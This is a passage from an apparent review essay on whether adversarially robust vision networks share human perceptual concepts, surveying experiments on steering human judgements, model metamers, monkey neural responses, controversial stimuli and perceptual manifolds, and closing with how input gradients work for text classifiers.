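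The random-noise estimate shows that the size of the change doesn't explain these results. Another control blended each photograph with a real picture of the target animal. A typical dog photograph is 130 units away, so moving 30 units towards it mixes in about 23% of it, and people still reported the original animal. Following a robust network's gradient therefore changes people's answers far more than moving the same distance straight towards a real example.

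The effect did not require photographs from the network's training set. Steering succeeded 51% of the time with pictures of the same animals from other sources, 55% with arbitrary pictures from the internet, and 70% with pure noise, though some of the pictures made from noise were unconvincing. Results changed little as display time varied from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, so the effect was not limited to brief glimpses.

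People were less sensitive than the networks. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so the fair comparison is with a second network of the same kind, trained from different starting weights and shown changes designed for the first. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as the second network's. More robust training did not always help. Changes designed with the network trained to resist changes of size 1 worked poorly on people, but those designed with the network trained at size 10 disrupted people's answers less efficiently than those from the network trained at size 3.

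Gaziv and his co-authors call these short routes between categories "wormholes" and describe them as bugs in human vision. But a change of 20/255 per pixel value is visible, and a program that concentrates it in the right places can draw a recognisable dog's face, so "dog" may be a sensible answer rather than a mistake. In that case, the result would not support Wei Dai's suggestion that people have adversarial examples of their own, which requires the answers to be errors. The distinction matters less for the question of concepts, because either way the changes that move the network towards "dog" also move people towards "dog".

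The nine-way choice probably makes the agreement look better than it is, because someone who sees a frog with patches of fur cannot answer "neither" or "a bit of both". The researchers partly addressed this by steering pictures towards two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird. The robust network often combined features of both in ways that people recognised, rather than simply putting one animal beside the other.

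### The attacks that beat the best networks

Gaziv and his co-authors used much larger changes than standard robustness tests do. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied attacks within the standard limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. They asked three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, to classify the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the network got wrong.

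The three people were also about 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals. The researchers assumed that people would label the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. This implies that people correctly labelled about 64% of the pictures that the network got wrong.

Bartoldson and his co-authors counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. Most of these showed nothing clear. In the other 39%, or about 284 pictures, most of the judges gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the team describes these pictures as clear depictions of the wrong class.

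Changes within the standard limit make the original label wrong for some small photographs. Tests that keep that label penalise a network for giving the answer most people would give. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy under attack rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

The deceptive pictures support the idea that robust networks and people share features, since AutoAttack made them without any information about human vision, using only the network. But they make up only about 11% of the successful attacks. In 72% of the successful attacks, the judges could still recognise the original class by the team's fairly lenient standard. People would therefore not make most of this network's remaining errors.

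Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however large networks and data sets become. They link this limit to the figure for human accuracy. The match is suggestive, but the human figure depends on attacks against a single network and on three judges, all from the research team. The same curves imply that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is far from practical.

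Ordinary networks can also produce pictures that fool people. Bartoldson and his co-authors cite a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues in which this worked only when people had limited time to look. Ordinary networks therefore already share some of people's sensitivity, and robust training strengthens this overlap.

### Inputs that a network treats as the same

These experiments test whether changes that matter to a network also matter to people, but not whether the two share invariances. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used model metamers to test this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The term "metamer" comes from colour research, where it means physically different lights that look identical to people.

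The researchers start from random noise and adjust its pixels until a network's response at a chosen stage of processing nearly matches its response to a natural picture. Engstrom and colleagues used a similar method to work backwards from a representation, but this one can match the network's response at any stage.

Each stage of these networks responds only to the output of earlier stages, so two pictures that match at one stage also match at every later stage and receive the same label. The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and responded to the two far more similarly than it would to two random pictures.

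If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when they name an object, people should be able to name the object in every metamer. Adversarial examples test whether the network responds to differences that people ignore, so a network could be perfectly robust to them and still produce metamers that people can't name.

About twenty people took part in each experiment and sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The researchers first tested ten ordinary vision networks. People could recognise metamers from the networks' early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell steadily at later stages and was close to chance at the last, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still labelled the metamers as reliably as the natural pictures.

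Training without labels produced much the same result, as did training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. People's recognition declined in the same way when they listened to metamers from two networks that recognise spoken words and tried to identify the word from a list of 793.

Adversarial training made metamers from the late stages more recognisable in every vision network tested. Training with random changes of the same size did not help. People still recognised late-stage metamers from the robust networks less well than natural pictures. They also chose from 16 categories, which makes the results look better than free descriptions would.

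To check whether smoother images explained the benefit of robust networks, the researchers added a rule favouring smoothness when they made metamers for an ordinary network. This improved recognition, but less than adversarial training did.

Among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not clearly have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks of all kinds, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, were equally robust, but the one that blurred its internal signals before shrinking them had much more recognisable metamers than the one that began with filters modelled on the visual cortex.

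The researchers then showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally could not recognise those from the late stages of an ordinary ResNet-50 either. Across 219 stages of vision networks, how well people recognised the metamers closely tracked how well the other networks did. Training only requires a network to tell photographs apart, so the network can ignore many other differences between possible inputs. The differences it ignores seem to depend on its design and training, so a picture that exploits them looks like noise to other networks and to people.

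Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for both humans and other networks to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of a network's idiosyncratic invariances. This explains the human results without assuming that the training brings a network closer to human concepts in particular, since it also makes the network more similar to other networks.

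People may have idiosyncratic invariances too, but testing this would require making metamers of a person's visual system, which nobody can do. The researchers reply that several changes to design and training reduced the idiosyncratic invariances in their networks, so a recognition system doesn't need so many.

Their hearing experiments also offer evidence about how much people contribute by choosing the threat model. Some networks were trained against changes to the sound wave, and others against changes to a cochleagram, a representation of the energy at each frequency over time, modelled on the inner ear. Training against cochleagram changes produced more recognisable metamers, so defining the attack in a way closer to human hearing seems to have made the networks' invariances more like those of humans.

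### Responses in the brain

Other researchers measure the activity of neurons instead of asking people what they see. They mostly record from the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested 21 recording sites there, each of which picks up activity from a small group of neurons. They measured how much a small adversarial change to a picture could alter a site's response, relative to the response's normal variation between pictures.

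The researchers could not compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they computed attacks on a model of the recording sites, which was based on a robust network and updated with new recordings over six days. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than single units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks. The measured sensitivity of the sites is a lower bound, because a better model of them could have found stronger attacks. Adding random noise to the images or blending them with other pictures affected the neurons much less than the attacks did.

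The same experiment shows that a neuron's response is weaker evidence about concepts than a person's answer, because changes found with a robust network can strongly affect a neuron without changing what a person would call the picture. The team altered pictures from the category each site responded to least, such as dogs for one site. Changes of length 10 raised the average response to 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the categories the sites responded to most. Yet the altered pictures usually did not look like members of those categories.

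Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended the work from single sites to patterns of activity across about ten sites. They recorded monkeys' neural responses to natural pictures one day, fitted a model overnight, and showed the monkeys altered pictures the next day. The alterations were nearly invisible, but they moved the activity in the intended direction by 2.7 times its normal spread, about two and a half times as far as in unintended directions. The model ranked the possible targets by difficulty fairly well but overestimated the size of the effect.

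Testing whether robust training is responsible for a good result requires comparing a robust model with an ordinary one. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one. The two networks were about equally good at predicting how face-selective sites in two monkeys would fire in response to natural photographs. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in eleven steps, each meant to produce a particular level of firing. The correlation between intended and actual firing was 0.855 in the first monkey and 0.711 in the second with the robust network, compared with 0.470 and 0.308 with the ordinary one.

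They also made pictures for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted weak firing. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the results. Its changes seemed to emphasise the outline of a face, while the ordinary network's emphasised hair and fur. A talk abstract for the *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes similar control with a robust vision transformer, and also calls the images more "shape-like".

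*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation close to the off-manifold account of gradients. In the earlier two-pixel example, where x₂ is zero in every real picture, suppose a neuron responds only to x₁. A model with weights (1, 5) predicts the neuron's response to real pictures as well as one with weights (1, 0). To raise the response, an experimenter changes the picture in the direction of the model's weights. A step of length 1 along (1, 0) raises x₁ by 1, but the same step along (1, 5) raises x₁ by only about 0.2, because most of it changes x₂, which the neuron ignores.

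The model with weights (1, 5) would still correctly predict the response to pictures made with the other model, because x₂ is zero in those too. The larger evaluation that Wang and colleagues set out to explain had found the same pattern: some models cannot produce pictures that drive neurons but can predict which pictures from other models will. In real photographs, x₂ corresponds to fine detail, which varies little, so the data hardly constrain a model's weights for it.

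If this is right, robust networks control a monkey's neurons better because the image changes they are sensitive to are closer to the data, and the neurons have also adapted to natural scenes. The brain and the network could then respond similarly because both reflect the statistics of natural images. That similarity is real, but it doesn't require them to divide the world into the same categories.

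A study of hearing found a similar result. In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) used an ordinary and a robust version of a word-recognition network to predict activity in people's auditory cortex, measured with fMRI scans. For natural sounds, the two versions made almost the same predictions and were about equally accurate. The researchers then synthesised sounds for which the two sets of predictions were uncorrelated, and played them to six new people. The robust network's accuracy remained high, while the ordinary network's fell almost to zero.

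The design gave neither network an advantage, since the sounds only had to make their predictions differ. But the experiment measured brain activity, and the participants did not report what they heard. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* reports that adversarial training made models of human fMRI responses to pictures more robust but less accurate at predicting those responses.

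### How the choice of image affects the conclusion

Experimenters who study invariance can show people only a few of the many inputs that a network treats as the same. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) points out that the appearance of such images depends heavily on the loss function used to make them. In general, a search minimises

distance between the two representations + λ · R(x)

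where R is an optional extra rule, called a regulariser, and λ sets its weight. The paper distinguishes three cases. With no regulariser, only the representation counts. A human-leaning regulariser favours pictures that look meaningful to people. An adversarial one favours pictures that look as different as possible from the original, for instance by rewarding a large distance on LPIPS, the measure calibrated on people's judgements of similarity.

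The same network can therefore seem to share people's invariances under one rule for choosing images but not under another. Feather and her co-authors left regularisers out of their main experiments for this reason, but the choice of images is not neutral without them either. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find pictures that late layers of ordinary networks treat as the same. Other networks recognised these pictures far better than they recognised metamers, even though the pictures were further from the originals.

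A single metamer that people cannot recognise shows that a network ignores something people don't, even if other metamers are recognisable. The objection is therefore more serious for the favourable results. A search that follows readable gradients tends to arrive at readable pictures, which also limited what the inversions by Engstrom and colleagues could show. Feather and her co-authors acknowledge that their method may not sample metamers evenly, and that this could affect comparisons between networks. Searching robust networks with an adversarial regulariser would better test how far their invariances match people's.

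The steering experiments avoid part of this problem because they test a narrower claim. If people call an altered image of a frog a dog, the change has worked, however it was found. These experiments establish that people and robust networks are both sensitive to changes in the directions tested. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that searches using their networks find every change that would alter people's answers, or that every change found this way will do so. A search that follows a network's gradient can find only changes that affect the network, so it would miss one that made every person see a dog instead of a cat but left the network's answer the same.

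## Where robust models and people still disagree

In the steering experiments, people often responded as the network did to image changes chosen for their effect on the network. The experiments don't show how many pictures people and robust networks would classify differently. People and good classifiers agree on most ordinary photographs, so finding pictures they classify differently requires searching specifically for disagreements.

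### Making two robust networks disagree

A controversial stimulus is a picture built so that two models confidently give different answers. Whatever a person answers, at least one model's answer will differ, so the picture is informative even if the experimenters can't predict what people will see. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the method in 2020, using gradient descent on the pixels to make pictures for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues recount that when only one network was robust, people tended to agree with it. When both were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the picture.

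A network that confidently labels a meaningless pattern "lion" clearly differs from people. But the pattern reveals little about where the network puts the boundary between lions and other things, since training only teaches a classifier to tell lions from other kinds of object. Reznik and colleagues, who include Golan, therefore searched only among pictures that BigGAN could produce. This generator, trained on ImageNet, turns a list of 128 random numbers and a class description into a picture. The researchers allowed any mixture of two classes, A and B, as the description. For a picture x and two classifiers f and g, they minimised

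−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

The sum is close to zero only if f's probability for A and g's probability for B are both close to 1. If both are 0.9, the sum is 0.21. If g's probability for B is only 0.01, the sum is at least 4.6.

The search ran for up to 500 rounds. Each round generated 22 pictures, scored them, and moved the next round towards the inputs that had scored best. The search did not use gradients, so readable gradients could not bias it towards readable pictures, as they might in the experiments on metamers. Here the generator made the pictures look like objects.

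The researchers formed all six pairs from four robust ImageNet networks and used eight classes, including lions, golden retrievers, race cars and container ships. For each pair of networks and each ordered pair of classes, they kept the three most controversial pictures, 1,008 in total. Eight searches per combination supplied all but 17 of these pictures, so disagreements were easy to find.

Sixty people recruited online judged 168 pictures each, with ten people judging each one. They had unlimited time to choose between two labels for each picture and to say whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the labels were two networks' conflicting answers.

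### Why the average had to be 50%

The table shows how often each network's answer matched a person's on the pictures made to target that network. The last column also takes confidence into account, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no correspondence.

| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.102 |
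| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.074 |

The average agreement across the four networks has to be 50% whatever people see, so it carries no information, even though the individual figures look like chance. The two networks behind each picture always give opposite answers, so a person's choice between the labels matches exactly one of them. If experimenters could build pictures on which two particular people always gave opposite answers, those two people's agreement with everyone else would also average 50%.

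If one of the networks had shared people's boundaries, people would have sided with it against each of the other three. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial human answers from each network's predictions, with a realistic amount of disagreement between people. The network used to generate the answers scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, which would leave the other three with an average of about 38%. In the real data, no network stood out. People's choices within each pair ranged from an even split to 42% versus 58%, and none of the splits differed significantly from even.

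The low scores were not due to people guessing, because people mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of nine people who saw a picture matched the tenth person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The researchers used this figure to estimate the noise ceiling, the best agreement a model could reach given how far people agree with one another. Even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, the networks matched them only 45% to 55% of the time. The confidence-weighted scores show a slight correspondence for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, but the other two networks' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

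### Networks that the search did not target

Scores are more informative when they come from networks that were not used to make the pictures, because the average of those scores was not fixed in advance. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on pictures made with the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. ResNet-101, the least robust of the four, agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L, the most robust.

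They then tested 17 other networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. These matched people's answers 67.3% of the time on average, and the best reached 73.2%. Two people who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. Pairs of these networks agreed only 67.2% of the time, so a robust network agreed with a person about as often as with another robust network. This fits the finding by Feather and colleagues that metamers depend on peculiarities of individual networks.

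The 14-percentage-point gap probably overstates how often robust networks and people would disagree on random pictures from the generator. All the pictures came from searches for disagreement between robust networks, and the 17 networks were trained in much the same way as the four, so they may share some of the faults that the search exploited. As with metamers, nobody can run the same search on a person.

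Among the 17 networks, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%, and the more robust networks did not agree more with people. Neither of two measures of agreement correlated significantly with the networks' size, ordinary accuracy or robust accuracy (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With so few networks, a correlation would have needed to be about 0.5 to reach significance, so a weak link remains possible. Feather and colleagues had also found no clear link between the robustness of adversarially trained networks and how well people recognised the metamers.

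None of the 17 was an ordinary network, so these results don't show that robust training fails to bring networks closer to people. The 2020 experiments, in which people sided with robust networks over ordinary ones, suggest that it helps. The new results suggest that more of the same training would not close the remaining gap. Reznik and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect further gains on this benchmark, by themselves, to improve agreement with people.

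### The pictures a network would call a cat

Reznik and colleagues avoided pictures that don't look like anything, but Salvatore and colleagues included them to find out how large a network's whole concept is. They define the perceptual manifold for a class c as every possible picture x for which the network's probability p(c | x) is above 0.9.

Nobody can list every picture that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence, so the experiment used samples. Each sample starts as static, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. The program follows the gradient of log p(c | x) upwards, resets any value that leaves the allowed range to the nearest limit, and stops as soon as p(c | x) passes 0.9. Repeating this from new static produces more samples.

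The researchers then measured how many directions the collection spreads over. They found the directions along which the pictures vary independently, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and computed the participation ratio:

d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has a variance of 1 and the other nine have 0.1 each, the ratio falls to 3.3 because most of the variance is in one direction.

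For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no robustness, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of one class it was about 10. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust ones. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

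Salvatore and colleagues call this an exponential misalignment because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension. If a picture could take ten distinguishable positions along each dimension, a 10-dimensional set would contain 10¹⁰ pictures and a 250-dimensional set would contain 10²⁵⁰.

The results were similar for CLIP, which matches pictures to captions. A picture belonged to a caption's manifold if its similarity to the caption was at least 0.6, although real photographs reach only about 0.3 for a vague caption. The captions included "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters. For both, the samples looked like static and the participation ratio was above 135,000. The number of pictures that CLIP matched to a caption therefore didn't depend on whether the caption meant anything.

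### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that these huge manifolds explain why adversarial examples exist. If the pictures that a network calls cats fill almost the whole space, there will be one close to any photograph of a truck. They work out a simplified case in which the manifold is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

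(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. A random pixel value between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two of them has a variance of 1/6, and each of these directions adds that much. The second term is the distance that remains along the ellipsoid's own directions if the picture lies beyond its edge. For CIFAR-10, the first term is 510 when d is 10 and only 2 when d is 3,060. In simulations with realistic radii, the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

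Measurements on real networks showed the same trend. The squared distance from random static to the manifold was about 600 when the manifold had the fewest dimensions and close to zero when it had the most. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern.

The ellipsoid explains this trend better than it explains actual attacks. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a squared length of only 3, far below 50. Dimension alone also does not determine distance, as Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a tiny ball around a single photograph has all 3,072 dimensions but is far from almost everything else.

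The sampling method also links the measured distances and dimensions. Each search stops at the first picture above the threshold. If the search barely has to move, the sample is still almost pure static, which varies in every direction, so a short distance almost guarantees a high participation ratio. The correlation between distance and dimension is therefore weak evidence that high dimension causes vulnerability. Robust networks also assign the right class a probability of only 60% to 70% on photographs they classify correctly, so a threshold of 0.9 is stricter for them, which could explain part of their lower dimension. Neither objection undermines the main observation that almost any pattern of static is close to another that an ordinary network confidently classifies as a cat.

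The appearance of the samples bears more directly on concepts. The table lists the classes whose samples Salvatore and colleagues judged recognisable in four CIFAR-10 networks, with the participation ratio of each class.

| Robust accuracy | Recognisable classes | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | About 3,060 on average |
| 43.21% | None | 1,397 to 3,016 |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307, 289 |
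| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

Only the most robust networks produced recognisable pictures, and only for the classes with the fewest dimensions. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy is about as robust as the first CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, yet all its samples looked like noise. Santurkar and colleagues did synthesise recognisable pictures with a robust classifier, but they started from blurs that already had the colours and layout of the target class, and they took a fixed number of steps instead of stopping at a confidence threshold. A robust network's gradient can apparently improve a picture that already resembles the class but still fail to produce a recognisable one from static.

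The samples also differ from photographs in their statistics. In photographs, coarse patterns are much stronger than fine ones, whereas in samples from a standard network, patterns at all scales are about equally strong. Samples from robust networks are closer to photographs in this respect, but the main directions in which they vary match those of photographs hardly better than chance. The off-manifold account explains why a robust network's gradient at a real photograph points along the data, but most of that alignment seems to disappear far from photographs.

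### Comparisons across many networks

If networks resisted attack because they saw as people do, networks that resemble people more should be harder to fool. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, which Hoak, Li and McDaniel presented in October 2025, compared 144 vision networks on 105 tests from Brain-Score, a public collection of benchmarks. Some tests compare a network's internal responses with recordings from the visual cortex, some compare its answers with people's, and others measure its accuracy on distorted or unusual pictures.

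They averaged the scores within each of these groups and compared the averages with accuracy under AutoAttack. Against pixel changes of up to 0.25/255, similarity to people's behaviour explained 6% of the variation in robust accuracy between networks, and similarity to brain recordings explained 9%. Against changes of up to 1/255, the figures were about 0% and 3%. Even the larger limit is only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. Only some of the networks had adversarial training, so the results probably compare networks that are mostly easy to fool.

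Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the averages did. More robust networks tended to have responses to textures that were closer to those of V2, an early area of the visual cortex. They also tended to rely more on shape when a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Hoak and colleagues conclude that particular kinds of alignment are associated with robustness. That is plausible, but with 105 tests and three attack strengths, some of the strongest correlations may be due to chance.

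The changes needed to fool a network can also become larger without falling more on the parts of an image that people find useful. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied 283 networks, most of them without adversarial training. For each of 1,000 photographs, they looked for the smallest change that altered a network's answer and compared its location with a map of the areas people use to recognise the object. The maps come from ClickMe, a project in which people marked such areas, for example animals' faces and the wheels of cars.

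It tended to take larger changes to fool more accurate networks (the correlation between accuracy and attack size was 0.70), but those changes tended to overlap less with the human maps (the correlation between accuracy and overlap was −0.53). Fooling the most accurate network, at 89.57% on ImageNet, took changes about as large as fooling adversarially trained ResNet-50s, yet the changes tended to avoid the areas people use, with an overlap score of −0.15. The score for a network with 78.98% accuracy was 0.38.

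The negative correlation is with accuracy, so it doesn't show that robust training makes attacks less meaningful. Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception to the trade-off, since attacks on them needed large changes and still overlapped moderately with the maps, although the networks were relatively inaccurate. Even so, Linsley and colleagues report that attacks on these networks altered the background at least as much as the object. The study's attack method took only three gradient steps, so it may have missed smaller changes that would have worked. The maps also record only where people look for evidence, so an attack that put static on a dog's face would still score well.

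### Training on people's judgements

Linsley and colleagues also tried to improve the overlap directly with the neural harmonizer, a training method that adds a loss to make a network's gradients resemble the human maps. The attacks needed to fool a ResNet-50 trained this way were 61% as large as those needed for an adversarially trained one, and the network was 14% more accurate. Attacks on the harmonized networks overlapped with the maps more than attacks on any other network, which is unsurprising because the training rewarded a match with such maps. The gain in robustness is more informative, because the loss did not reward it. Ganz and colleagues had also found that networks became more robust when their gradients were trained to point in meaningful directions.

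Neither gradients nor boundaries show which things a network treats as similar. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared people's judgments of similarity with networks' by asking people to pick the odd one out of three pictures. A network's choice is the picture left after pairing the two with the most similar internal representations.

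When all three pictures came from broadly different categories, a standard vision transformer agreed with people 36% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When two pictures came from the same class and the third from another, ordinary classifiers agreed with people at a rate close to or above 89%, the limit set by people's disagreement with one another. A network can therefore agree with people about which photographs belong to the same class but do little better than chance at matching their judgments of how different classes relate.

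To improve agreement with people, the researchers adjusted one network's representation to fit 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people. They used this network to label ten million new triplets of ImageNet pictures, then trained other networks on those labels. Agreement on the broad comparisons rose to 66–69%. This can exceed the 62% agreement between people because the networks are scored against the majority's answer.

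The retrained networks were also more robust to unusual pictures. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong even though people usually don't. This suggests that a more human sense of similarity helps with such pictures. ImageNet-A does not test resistance to small deliberate changes, so the study neither supports nor contradicts the claim that adversarial robustness and human concepts tend to occur together.

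### Fixed near photographs, free elsewhere

A simple model shows how robust networks can influence what people see in pictures and still classify many pictures differently from people. Suppose all pictures lie along a line, with every photograph of a frog at −10 and every photograph of a dog at 10. Adversarial training against changes of up to 1 requires a network to answer "frog" at every point from −11 to −9 and "dog" at every point from 9 to 11, but the answer can switch anywhere between −9 and 9.

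Suppose one network switches at −5 and another at 5, while people switch at 0. Both networks are perfectly robust within the threat model. Every picture between −5 and 5 is controversial, because the first network calls it a dog and the second a frog. People agree with each network on half of these pictures, as they did in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues. A third network that switches at 3 would match people on 70% of them, close to the average for the networks the search had not targeted. Training against changes of up to 2 would not need to move any of these boundaries, because all three networks already withstand changes of that size.

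Steering also works in this one-dimensional model. Moving a picture of a frog to the right makes it more dog-like to both networks and people, and eventually both classify it as a dog, but they differ on how far it has to move. Real images also have many directions in which a network and a person may disagree completely, so the model shows only that the two sets of results are compatible.

ImageNet leaves plenty of room for robust models and people to disagree, because two photographs are typically more than twenty times as far apart as the largest change the usual attack can make. Reznik and colleagues similarly explain their results by noting that adversarial training directly constrains a network's decision boundaries only near natural images.

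The effects of training spread further than the threat model requires, which is why robust networks have much smaller perceptual manifolds than ordinary ones and why the 17 untargeted networks matched people much more often than chance. But this spread depends on the network's design and training, so it can differ between two equally robust networks. In the line model, a large enough threat model would force every boundary to 0, but with real pictures, larger changes begin to alter what people see long before the neighbourhoods around different photographs meet.

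### Learning what pictures are probable

Reznik and colleagues suggest that training a classifier on how probable pictures are, as well as on their labels, could also constrain it on images unlike photographs. Golan and colleagues' 2020 study found that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, classifiers with this generative training predicted people's answers to controversial pictures better than purely discriminative ones, which learn only to assign labels.

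Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the balance between the two kinds of training while keeping the network's design and data the same. They used joint energy-based models, which rely on the identity

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term on the right is the usual classifier objective. The second rewards the network for assigning high probability to real pictures. Training for the second term follows the network's gradient, with added noise, towards pictures that the network currently assigns high probability, then lowers their probability relative to real pictures. If the network assigned high probability to static, this procedure would tend to find the static and lower its probability. Adversarial training has no comparable step, because it searches only near the training pictures.

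The researchers trained networks at 11 settings, from purely discriminative (0) to purely generative (1), and compared them with people on six benchmarks. The best match was always at an intermediate setting. This setting was about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do, as recorded in the ClickMe maps, and about 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. For the other four benchmarks, which included judgements of similarity and glossiness, it was about 0.5 or 0.6.

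The poor results at the generative end are partly unavoidable, since a network trained only on the probability of pictures never learns the labels that several of the benchmarks require. The comparison with the discriminative end is more informative. Some generative training gave better results on every benchmark than purely discriminative training did. Chang Ortega and colleagues tested distorted photographs but not adversarial attacks or controversial pictures. No one has yet tested on ImageNet whether generative training would bring a large classifier's boundaries closer to people's in the regions where robust networks now disagree with them.

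## What an aligned gradient would mean for text

Text changes only in whole characters or words, not by tiny amounts as pixels do, so it is less clear what a text classifier's input gradient points towards or what a person could recognise in it.

### From words to gradients

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) used a vocabulary of 87,008 words, each with an embedding of 256 numbers. The rest of the network works on these numbers, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each embedding, as it does for each pixel in an image.

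The gradient at one word is another list of 256 numbers, which nobody can read directly. It becomes readable as a ranking of replacement words. If e is the embedding of the current word, e′ that of a possible replacement, and g the gradient at that position, then

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used a form of this first-order estimate to attack text classifiers. One gradient computation estimates the effect of every possible swap at every position, whereas finding the exact effects would require running the classifier on each altered text.

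Suppose two classifiers correctly label the review "a good film" as positive but have different gradients at the word "good". For simplicity, let each word's embedding have two numbers, the first for sentiment and the second for whether the word refers to time. "Good" is (1, 0), "decent" is (0.6, 0), "bad" is (−1, 0) and "Tuesday" is (0, 3). The table gives the estimated rise in the loss for each classifier.

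| Replacement for "good" | Gradient (−2, 1.5) | Gradient (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| decent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| bad | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Tuesday | 6.5 | 2.0 |

The first classifier's gradient ranks "a Tuesday film" as the best attack, although "Tuesday" has nothing to do with quality. The second classifier's gradient ranks "a bad film" first, which is the change a person would make to reverse the review. This is the closest text equivalent of a gradient that adds a dog's muzzle to a picture of a frog. If the second number hardly varied among the words that occur in this position, the 1.5 would be the kind of leftover sensitivity that off-manifold robustness removes.

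The gradient estimates the effect of swapping a word by extending a straight line from the current word. A swap is a long step, so the estimate is often wrong. In the attacks studied in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), the gradient ranked the best replacement first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Attackers therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist, then run the model on each candidate. The words in a successful attack may not be the ones the gradient ranked highest, so the attack may be unreadable even if the gradient is readable.

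### Steps that land between words

Digital pictures usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a change of 4/255 moves a value by four levels and gives another valid picture. But in text, a small step from the embedding of "good" leads to a point that isn't the embedding of any word.

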